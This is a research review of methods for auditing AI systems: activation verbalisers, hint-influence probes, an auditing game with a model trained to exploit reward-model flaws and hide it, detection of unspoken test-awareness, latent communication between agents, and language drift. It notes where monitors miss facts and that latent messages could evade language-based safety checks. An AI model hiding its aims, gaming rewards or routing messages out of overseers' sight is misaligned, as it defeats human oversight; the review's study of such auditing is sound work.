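An asterisk marks a gain that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. As a monitor, the reconstructor turns each account into a vector and compares that vector with the activation or with the explanation's vector.

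Except for the entailment model, the monitors that read explanations or activations gained 58% to 74% at identifying the conversation, but at most 18% at rejecting close rivals. Most of that 18% came from wording, because it disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account. The judge's gain from explanations remained after the paraphrase. It ranged from 12% to about 26% across both models, and was highest for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the transcript.

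The transcript result partly follows from the setup, because another judge had already used the transcript to choose the rivals. But the small entailment model, which only checks whether one text implies another, also gained 63% from the transcript, so the deciding facts were easy to find there. The judge also used the explanations, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the explanation and the true account.

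This test can't show explanations beating the transcript. Let Y be whether an account is true, and let Z, h and T be the explanation, the activation and the transcript. If the transcript settles Y, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

because each step can only lose information. The experiment therefore measures how much of the transcript's detail survives in the explanation. It is a demanding measure, since one activation near the end of a conversation has to preserve the exact detail that a rival changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and that true claims were more likely to recur in explanations from neighbouring positions. They advise auditors to read for recurring themes. Denamganaï's results support that advice and suggest that relying on a single explanation for a detail would be a mistake.

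The other tools did no better overall. With text from Gemma's Activation Oracle, the judge gained 19% at the autoencoder's layer and 8% at the oracle's usual layer. With the logit lens, it gained 2% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma. Denamganaï asked the oracle only to "Describe this text", which wasn't one of its training questions, so the figures may underestimate how well the oracle works when the auditor asks about a specific claim.

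### Looking for a private convention

Verbalisers might do badly with close rivals because they put the missing details into a code that only their own reconstructors can read. If so, a verbaliser's own reconstructor should recover more from its explanations than another model's reconstructor does. Denamganaï tested this by having each model's reconstructor read the other model's explanations.

For Qwen, the outsider gained just as much from the explanations, so there was no sign of a useful private code. For Gemma, the verbaliser's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than the outsider, which suggests that this pair shares a convention. That advantage appeared only with the original wording of the true accounts. With paraphrases, the outsider did 18 points better, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Since both autoencoders failed with close rivals, private codes can't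 be the main reason for those failures.

Denamganaï also had another language model reword the explanations. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way towards that of an unrelated conversation, while shuffling the same words moved it 15%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation, reordering its points or translating it into French did little damage. These results suggest that the reconstructors rely mostly on the meaning of the English. However, about one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and a human reader couldn't have identified those paraphrases from the text.

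### Did the hint cause the answer?

Explanations would be most useful for facts that the transcript does not settle. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint changed a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and each prompt contained a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". In some cases, the model had answered B without the hint and switched to D with it. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model had already given. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter, so a reader can tell whether the hint changed the answer only by checking the run without it.

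The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while those in the controls were often right, so a monitor could do well just by checking hints against the right answers. This shortcut alone would score 0.82 on one of the two sets of questions. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong.

A linear probe found information in the activation just before the answer about whether a hint had changed that answer. Given one case where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, the probe ranks them correctly with a probability of 0.72 or 0.73 for Qwen, depending on the set of questions, and 0.76 or 0.87 for Gemma. Guessing would give 0.5. The Qwen figures are probably slightly too high, because Denamganaï tried nine positions and kept the best. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen at that position, or the 630 for Gemma, mentioned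 a hint. Monitors that read the explanations gained no more than 8%.

Explanations taken at the end of the hint did describe it, but they did so whether or not it changed the answer. An auditor who read explanations from several positions would have learned that there was a hint, but not whether it changed the answer. The probe is limited too, because the repeated runs show that the hint changed the answer but not that the model used the direction in the activation that the probe found.

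Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, drew a different lesson from a similar test. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from an explanation whether the square had caused the error. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and better training methods didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.

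Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general claim. The two results may still be compatible, because the studies read activations at different positions. Bazzani and Mossing took their explanations from the square itself, whereas Denamganaï's probe worked best just before the answer and was close to chance at the end of the hint. But that hint came before the question, so the model had much less information at that point than Qwen3-8B had at the square. Training a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the square would show whether the information was missing from them or the verbaliser left it out.

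Omissions like these matter because people may expect too much of the explanations. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes this could treat the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence, which in the hint test would have meant clearing every answer.

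### What auditors have found with explanations

Most of the successes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report come from using explanations to suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before any clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found such data. The explanations didn't need to be accurate in detail here, because the researchers could check their suspicion against the data.

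The researchers also edited explanations and fed the results back into the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation referred to a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with a word such as "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation made the model more likely to give an odd number.

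These edits used the ordinary meanings of the words, so they are better evidence against a private code than any reconstruction score. But they don't settle what the activation was, because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the added vector may act like an extra instruction in the prompt. In that case, the result wouldn't show that the model had held a belief about its reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its response. They sampled explanations at 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards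 "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it.

Something in the activations therefore tracks the difference between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld object that it could be tracking the artificial style of the prompts, which all these changes would affect in the same way. The method also missed cases. In one evaluation, the model's written remarks that it was being tested were more frequent than signs of this in the explanations. Explanations from words right next to those remarks contained no such sign.

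The most demanding trial was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, which it had learned about from invented documents, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With explanations and the chance to talk to the model, they could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. Explanations also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the data from the first stage of training. That data included the invented documents, and those agents found them almost immediately without explanations.

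The verbaliser in this game began as a copy of the deceptive model, so its own weights may already have contained information about the flaws. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues showing that verbalisers' explanations often reflect their own knowledge instead of the other model's. An auditor could check for this by giving the verbaliser activations from a version of Haiku without the hidden aim. If the explanations still mentioned the flaws, that information would be coming from the verbaliser.

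*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem. The researchers used verbalisers made for ordinary models to study versions of those models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word. The verbalisers had no prior information about the word. The researchers subtracted the ordinary model's activation from the altered model's on the same input and verbalised the difference, which revealed the word for most of the altered models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the transcript contains no clue to the word. Reading activations can therefore reveal facts of this kind that are missing from a transcript, but the same approach did not match the best existing methods at detecting models with broader misaligned behaviour.

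They also tested whether the explanations respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations, such as "king" − "man" + "woman", which should give "queen". Explanations of the combined vector named the expected word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never named the subtracted word. If the verbaliser used an arbitrary private code, its explanations would not name the expected English words.

### Longer training and better recipes

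The studies disagree about whether more training makes explanations more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that scores on five tests of what explanations reveal rose over training, though sometimes only slightly, with one going from 83% to 86%. The share of false claims stayed about the same, and the writing got worse. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer or the period in which someone wrote a book. Reconstruction improved throughout, so an auditor who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could end up with a worse tool for some questions.

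Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces useful information with details that help the reconstructor more. They improved results on most of their tests by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. The extra layers matter because a single layer can miss a fact. For six of the secret words they tested, explanations of an early layer revealed the word more reliably than explanations of the layer the verbaliser had trained on.

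Their explanations could even help a model report things it failed to work out from the text. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language from a few explanations than from the writing itself. Denamganaï's limit still holds, because it concerns how much information the text contains, not how much a particular reader can extract. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger reader, did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

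To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Denamganaï's framework predicts this incentive to be vague. An account such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a verbaliser rewarded only for truth can score well without giving the auditor any information.

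## Auditing messages made of internal state instead of words

An activation verbaliser describes an activation that stays inside one model, but some multi-agent systems send messages by copying activations from one language model into another. These latent messages have no symbols to count and almost never repeat exactly, so an auditor can't start by listing a vocabulary. The auditor can still replace a message and watch what the receiver does, and most of the evidence about these systems comes from experiments like that.

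### What the agents pass

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods and distinguishes three main kinds of internal state that a model can send. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the input to the first layer. A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs for a token, after mixing in information from earlier tokens. A key-value cache stores two vectors for every token at each layer, a key and a value, so that the model can look back at earlier tokens without processing them again. For each new token, the model computes a query, multiplies it by each stored key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights.

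A cache entry can contain information about more than its own token. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read some worked examples and then a question, and deleted the cache entries for the examples before the model answered. It got 62.3% of the questions right, compared with 58.4% when it had never read the examples. The entries for the question apparently contained useful information from the examples. An auditor therefore can't assume that deleting the entries for a passage removes its content from the message.

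Four systems show the range of designs. CIPHER, from Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, passes weighted embeddings. A model normally computes a probability for every token and then picks one. With CIPHER, it sends the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

message vector = Σ p(token) · embedding(token).

Suppose a model gives "9" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The message is the weighted average, (0.55, 0.45), so the receiver gets information about both options. On five reasoning tasks, models that debated in this form did 0.5% to 5.0% better than models that debated in words. Pham and colleagues call the messages readable because a person can look up the token with the nearest embedding. Here that token is "9", so the lookup loses the information about "6" that the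 method was meant to preserve.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that passes whole key-value caches between agents and needs no training. The agents are copies of one model with different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent first runs for a few dozen steps without choosing any words. At each step, it multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix so that the result resembles an input embedding, then feeds that result back in. The program then places the agent's cache in front of the next agent's. The cache covers the instructions and the question as well as the wordless steps. Only the last agent writes text. When the agents worked in sequence, Zou and colleagues found an average gain of 2.8% over agents that communicated in text, with 70.8% fewer output tokens.

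*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, in which agents pass hidden states instead of text. The sender writes a plan, and the program collects the sender's last-layer hidden state at each token. A small trained network adapts these vectors for the receiver. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, a receiver based on Qwen2.5-7B completed 70.5% of familiar kinds of task with these messages, 64.3% with the plan as text and 62.1% with no message.

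Cache-to-Cache connects two different models. A trained network, the projector, converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds it to the receiver's own cache. A gate at each layer switches this addition on or off. Fu and colleagues report accuracy about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text messages, and answers about 2.5 times as fast.

The capacity of latent messages, which their supporters often cite, doesn't show how much the receiver learns. Liu estimates that choosing one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can store more than 40,000, but a list of random numbers of the same length would take up just as much space. A higher score doesn't show that the receiver learned anything from the message either, because extra vectors could change how the receiver works without giving it any information about the question.

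### Changing the message and keeping the receiver

To find out what causes a gain, the auditor keeps the receiver's prompt, weights and settings fixed and changes only the message that enters it. Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Right message against no message | The total effect of using the channel |
| Mismatched message, made by the same sender for another question, against no message | The effect of receiving a normal message, whatever question it was about |
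| Right message against mismatched message | The value of content produced for this question |
| Blank message, full of zeros, against no message | Side effects of putting something in the channel |
| Random values, with the same average and spread as the right message, against the right message | Whether the channel affects the receiver at all |
| Message that the receiver made itself, with the same amount of computation, against the right message | Whether a separate sender adds anything |

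The earlier tests of positive listening and causal influence measured whether a different message changes the receiver's behaviour. Comparing correct and mismatched messages in this way also measures whether the correct content improves the answers.

A blank cache still takes attention weight, so it can make the receiver perform worse than no cache would, even if the real cache contained nothing useful. Suppose the receiver has only one entry, which is useful and gets a score of 2 from a query. That entry gets all the weight. If the auditor adds seven entries full of zeros, each one scores 0, and the useful entry's weight falls to e²/(e² + 7) ≈ 0.51. Nearly half the weight then goes to values of zero.

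Mismatched messages avoid this problem because they are ordinary messages. If the auditor shuffles the messages among a batch of questions, the receiver gets the same set of messages, and only their pairing with the questions changes. A difference in the score then can't be due to unusual-looking messages.

The auditor also needs to know how the receiver was trained. When Du and colleagues gave their Qwen2.5-7B receiver mismatched messages, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the score with no message. But they had trained the receiver to respond differently to correct and mismatched messages, and it hardly distinguished them for about the first 2,000 training steps. When they left out this part of the training, success with correct messages was only 58.8%, and they report that the receiver learned to ignore the messages. The test is good evidence that this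 receiver used the content, but it doesn't show that a receiver would do so without that training.

They also applied random rotations to the vectors to destroy meaningful structure, but this control is harder to interpret. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as receiver, success on familiar tasks was 59.1% with rotated messages, compared with 61.2% with the right ones, 53.6% with mismatched ones and 50.5% with none. A rotation changes the numbers in a message but keeps the distances and angles between the vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that the content is gone, and the receiver may still have been getting information from them.

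### Splitting one score into two effects

Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu applied these comparisons to LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They used two sizes of the Qwen3 model and three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH-500 (competition maths). For each question, they averaged the results of four mismatched messages. The overall effect is then an exact sum:

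right − none = (mismatched − none) + (right − mismatched).

| Benchmark and model | Questions × runs | Overall effect (points) | Effect of a mismatched message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
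| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, receiving a message lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 6.17 points, and having the right content in the message raised it by 5.17. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancelled out, the channel made almost no difference to the overall score, and an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed that the receiver was using the content.

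On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, or nine more correct answers on 60 problems. On average, messages about other problems produced five of those nine, and the right content accounted for the other four. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, or from almost nothing to seven or eight problems. For Qwen3-8B, the content effect was less than one problem out of 40, and its interval includes zero, as do the intervals on ARC-Challenge.

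Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver made itself gave mixed results. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. The content was useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20). But the sender's message also beat no message by 10 points, so the receiver's own message was no better than none, which makes the result weaker evidence that the sender was valuable. Even a message about a different problem added 8 points, more than the receiver's own message about the right one. Zhang and Emu don't explain this, and with 40 problems and one run, an auditor shouldn't rely much on it.

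### Facts that only the sender has

If a receiver can solve a problem by itself, a small content effect may mean either that the message contains nothing useful or that the receiver doesn't need what it contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these explanations by writing questions that the receiver could answer only with the sender's help. The sender reads four pairs of invented words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver gets one word and must choose its partner from four options. The pairs are new for each question, so the receiver can't know them from training.

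One test ran 500 questions three times with LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B. With the right cache, the receiver answered every question correctly. As a control, the sender read a list in the same format whose pairs didn't answer the question. With the resulting caches, the receiver scored between 23.4% and 25.2%, about what guessing would give.

With mismatched caches, the receiver scored only 11%, well below guessing. About 64% of the time, it chose the letter that was correct for the question the cache came from. With irrelevant caches, only 21% to 23% of its answers matched that letter. The receiver was clearly using the content of the mismatched cache, but we can't tell which content. The sender's cache depends on its question as well as the word pairs, so it may have contained the sender's own answer. The receiver could have looked up a pair or copied a letter.

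The result held for four other models from three families. With the right cache, three of them scored above 99%, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored between 84% and 86%. The result also held when short paragraphs replaced the lists of pairs. When the researchers also put the word pairs in the receiver's prompt, it answered every question correctly even with a mismatched cache, so a wrong message did harm only when the receiver lacked the pairs.

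### Questions the receiver can answer alone

Cheng and colleagues next tested LatentMAS on standard benchmarks, using 500 questions and five runs for each combination of model and benchmark. Failing to find a difference between right and mismatched caches wouldn't show that the difference is small, so they used an equivalence test. They chose a limit of 2.8 points in advance, because 2.8% was the gain that Zou and colleagues had reported over text. A combination passes if the data rule out a content effect of 2.8 points or more in either direction. All seven combinations with Qwen3 models passed. Five of them also have a score for the receiver without any cache:

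| Model and benchmark | No cache | Zeros | Mismatched cache | Right cache | Right minus mismatched, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 90.8% | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% | 88.3% | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 96.6% | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
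| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2% | 60.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

For the larger Qwen3-14B, the content effect was −0.44 on GSM8K and −0.04 on ARC-Challenge. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the right cache gave no detectable advantage, but the results varied too much to pass the equivalence test.

These results make it unlikely that content specific to each question explains a gain as large as 2.8% on these benchmarks. They don't refute the gain Zou and colleagues reported, because that came from comparing caches with text. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the models may have memorised some of them and needed the message less. To check this, Cheng and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B comparison on GSM8K's official test questions. The right cache did 0.64 points worse than a mismatched one, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results.

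We can split the Qwen3-4B result on GSM8K as Zhang and Emu did. The overall effect is 90.76 − 92.36 = −1.60 points, which combines −3.12 from receiving a mismatched cache and +1.52 from the right content. The signs match those in the earlier split of −6.17 and +5.17, which is encouraging, but the effects are much smaller. The two studies used different questions and settings, so both results may be right. Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers with the right cache and Zhang and Emu had 300, so the smaller estimate deserves more weight.

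With random caches, every Qwen3 model answered at most 9 of 500 questions correctly. An auditor who compared the right cache only with random values would have concluded that the cache's content was essential, even for questions where a mismatched cache worked just as well.

Results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, show a less obvious way that a blank cache can mislead. Replacing the right cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a mismatched cache lowered it by 0.4. The scores in the table split the 14.7 points into three parts. The zeros themselves account for 3.7, because the receiver did better with no cache than with a blank one. Having any normal cache accounts for 10.6, and having the right one for 0.4.

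Part of those 10.6 points reflects how often the marking program could find an answer, rather than medical accuracy. Without a cache, the program found no answer in 554 of the 2,500 responses and counted them as wrong. With the right cache, this happened only 34 times. Among the responses it could read, the receiver was correct 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with the right one. The unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, so these figures don't show that the cache made the receiver worse at medicine. They do suggest that the cache helped mainly by getting the receiver to finish with an answer in the expected format.

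### Three systems, one test

Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented-word test to Cache-to-Cache and to KVComm, which passes the cache from selected layers only. In their KVComm test, this was 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. The receiver was Qwen3-8B each time, and each score is the average of three runs of 500 questions:

| System | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Irrelevant cache | Zeros | Facts in the receiver's prompt |
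|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS passed on everything the receiver needed. KVComm passed on some of it, and the right cache beat a mismatched one in all three runs. With Cache-to-Cache, the right cache scored +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points relative to a mismatched one, so there is no sign that facts from the sender reached the receiver. Replacing the cache with zeros cut the Cache-to-Cache score from 23% to 6% and the KVComm score only from 32% to 24%, so that test alone would have ranked Cache-to-Cache above KVComm.

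These results apply only to the versions tested. Fu and colleagues trained their projector on text that both models had read, so it may never have learned to pass on facts that the receiver couldn't see. Most of their published results also involve a much smaller receiver. Cheng and colleagues don't dispute the gains Fu and colleagues reported. An auditor can still conclude that "the agents share their caches" poorly describes what one agent can learn from another.

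Putting the facts in the receiver's prompt worked at least as well as any cache. Cheng and colleagues meant this as a check that the questions were answerable, and they warn against using it to rank text against caches. But it does show that text could convey everything the receiver needed for this task.

### Swapping one fact

A mismatched message differs from the right one in many ways at once, so the auditor can run a more precise test by changing one fact that the sender sees and predicting the receiver's new answer. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Partway through this process, the sender turns its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver uses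 while revising its own answer. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained only the small networks that write and read the messages.

In the simplest task, the two agents hold different links in a chain of facts. A small model called Tiny-A2D answered correctly 72.9% of the time with the right message, 8.6% with no message and 9.3% with a mismatched one. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%.

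In a second task, one agent knows which of ten slots to look up, but it has to request the code from the other agent, which has the table, and wait for a reply. A larger model, Dream-7B, scored 100% with the right messages, 9.8% with none and 0% with mismatched ones. When the researchers changed an entry in the table, the receiver gave the new code every time. This is the strongest evidence yet that a latent message contained a particular fact, because the researchers predicted what the new answer would be as well as that it would change.

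The third task used 1,000 science questions, each with eight options and two supporting facts. Each agent saw one of the facts. Dream-7B scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with mismatched ones. Gazzaev and colleagues emphasise the content effect of 34.0 points (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2). Most of it is the damage done by wrong messages:

80.8 − 72.6 = (46.8 − 72.6) + (80.8 − 46.8), or 8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0.

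The channel therefore improved the receiver's score by 8.2 points, not 34. Training had also favored messages that preserved the label of the correct answer, and the researchers chose mismatched messages from questions with a different label. A message in this task might contain little more than the letter of one of the eight options, and no scientific fact. An auditor could test this by reordering the options after the sender has produced its message. If the receiver still chose the old letter, the message conveyed only that letter.

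The timing of messages also affects accuracy. On the science questions, the agents scored 87.8% with a single exchange just before the final answer, better than with four exchanges along the way. In the lookup task, they scored only 10.8% with a single late exchange, because the agent with the table didn't know which code to send. An auditor who replaces only the last message could miss an early one that the result depended on.

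### The rest of the message

Before swapping a fact, the auditor has to suspect that the message contains it, and a successful test leaves the rest of the message unexplained. In Gazzaev and colleagues' system, each message has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits of storage, while choosing one of eight options takes only 3 bits. The remaining space may be redundant or empty, but it could also contain facts from the sender's private context that no test question covered.

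Zhang and Emu suggest a way to find where the tested content is. The auditor starts with a mismatched message, restores one part of the right message, and measures how strongly the receiver now favours the right answer:

share restored = (score with that part − score with mismatched message) / (score with right message − score with mismatched message).

A part that scores close to 1 contains nearly everything that changed this answer. The method narrows down where to look, but the auditor still has to work out what that part means for other questions.

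Probes can recover facts that someone has labelled. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analyses a system of four agents that pass hidden states, and finds that a linear classifier can identify the task almost perfectly and the agents' roles nearly as well. It also finds that most of the available space seems to be unused. These probes can show that a message came from the critic during a maths problem, which is useful, but they don't reveal what the criticism was.

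A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a short list of active features from a large set, can be used to find candidate meanings that nobody labelled in advance. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies one with 4,096 features to messages between two models, compares the features that appear in different tasks, and rebuilds messages after deleting the features at one position. Someone still has to give each feature a meaning, and that meaning needs the same tests on the receiver as any other dictionary entry. Descriptions from an activation verbaliser, or from the "debug mode" that Zou and colleagues built to turn their agents' wordless steps into text, need those tests too.

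Some of the unread content may not matter. In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare latent and text messages. A probe identified concepts with 99.4% accuracy from the latent features and 80.4% from text. When Wenzel converted internal states into text and back, 88% of the features disappeared and different ones took their place. Yet on tasks that used concepts across languages, latent messages never did better than text, and adding latent features to text didn't help. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly reflect wording rather than meaning the tasks needed. The number of features lost in text is therefore a poor measure of how much agents can tell each other without words. Wenzel notes that harder tasks might still reveal an advantage for latent messages.

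Poor task results are less reassuring to an auditor looking for private information or hidden instructions, because a detail can be irrelevant to a benchmark and still affect the receiver in another situation. Du and colleagues acknowledge that agents could use latent messages to evade safety measures that check language. Liu recommends natural language wherever people need to oversee an exchange, and latent messages for intermediate steps between closely linked agents.

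Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a closed model, because they can't read or replace its hidden states. They would need the developer to disclose whether its agents can pass internal state to one another, which layers and positions the messages come from, and whether the system keeps copies of them. They would also need a way to insert other messages. Zhang and Emu argue that controlled comparisons should be a standard part of evaluating latent communication. Cheng and colleagues advise builders to ask for a test with mismatched caches before accepting that a channel carries content. Developers could publish the results of such tests on their own systems without releasing the models' weights.

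## Auditing messages that look like ordinary language

When agents have trained together for a reward, the ordinary meaning of an English word in their messages is only a hypothesis about how they use it. Auditors therefore have reason to run the same tests on these messages that they would run on invented symbols or hidden states, even though the messages seem readable.

### Familiar words with new uses

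Language drift happens when agents that start with human language come to use it differently as they train on a task. If a sender starts using "punk" to mean children and the receiver learns that meaning, their task score stays the same, as with any relabelling. The agents first learn ordinary meanings from human text, but the task reward doesn't penalize them for changing those meanings together.

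Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift with two small translation networks. The first turned French photo captions into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding the first network according to how probable the second found the correct German caption. They used human English captions only afterwards, to measure how far the messages had drifted. The scores are in BLEU:

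| Further training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, plus a reward for fitting the photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, plus a reward for likely English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, plus both extra rewards | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With only the task reward, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. One message about an old man in a black jacket left out the man and ended by repeating "table", yet the second network's German output still mentioned a man. In one trained pair, the sender wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

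Rewarding agents for likely English removed most of the visible damage to their messages but didn't fix the meanings. Their messages were slightly more probable English than those of agents trained with both extra rewards, but further from the correct translation. Lee and colleagues also found some swapped words in these messages. Fluent English is therefore poor evidence that the words have their usual meanings.

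The photograph reward came from a separate model that scores how well a caption fits an image, so it favoured "child" for pictures of children. Combining it with the reward for likely English gave the best results on both measures, and the researchers saw no swaps like "punk". The benefit partly carried over to talks, which have no photographs. In talks, the sender matched the human translator's noun 43% of the time, compared with 39% without the photograph reward.

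### Drift in reasoning models

Developers now train language models to reason with a similar reward. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this reward puts no limit on drift. They define drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ),

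where z is the reasoning, y is the answer, P gives the probabilities for human writing, π gives the model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reward depends only on y, so z can change without limit. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit drift, because the model scores badly if it makes the example text too improbable.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. They conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. The proof supports this less than it seems to, because their definition of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would write but gets the problem right 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.37, and at 99.9999% it would be 1.06. Drift grows without limit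 as the errors disappear, even though the reasoning is still ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this case, but argue that if the same reasoning leads people to a wrong answer and the model to the right one, its meaning must have changed. The model might instead be ignoring what it wrote.

The practical evidence is mixed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and Sullivan and Koller cite its developers' finding that penalising the mixture made the text more readable but hurt performance. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, the networks with the least drift also translated best. A cap on drift lowers the best performance agents could reach in theory, but it can still help agents that are far from that maximum.

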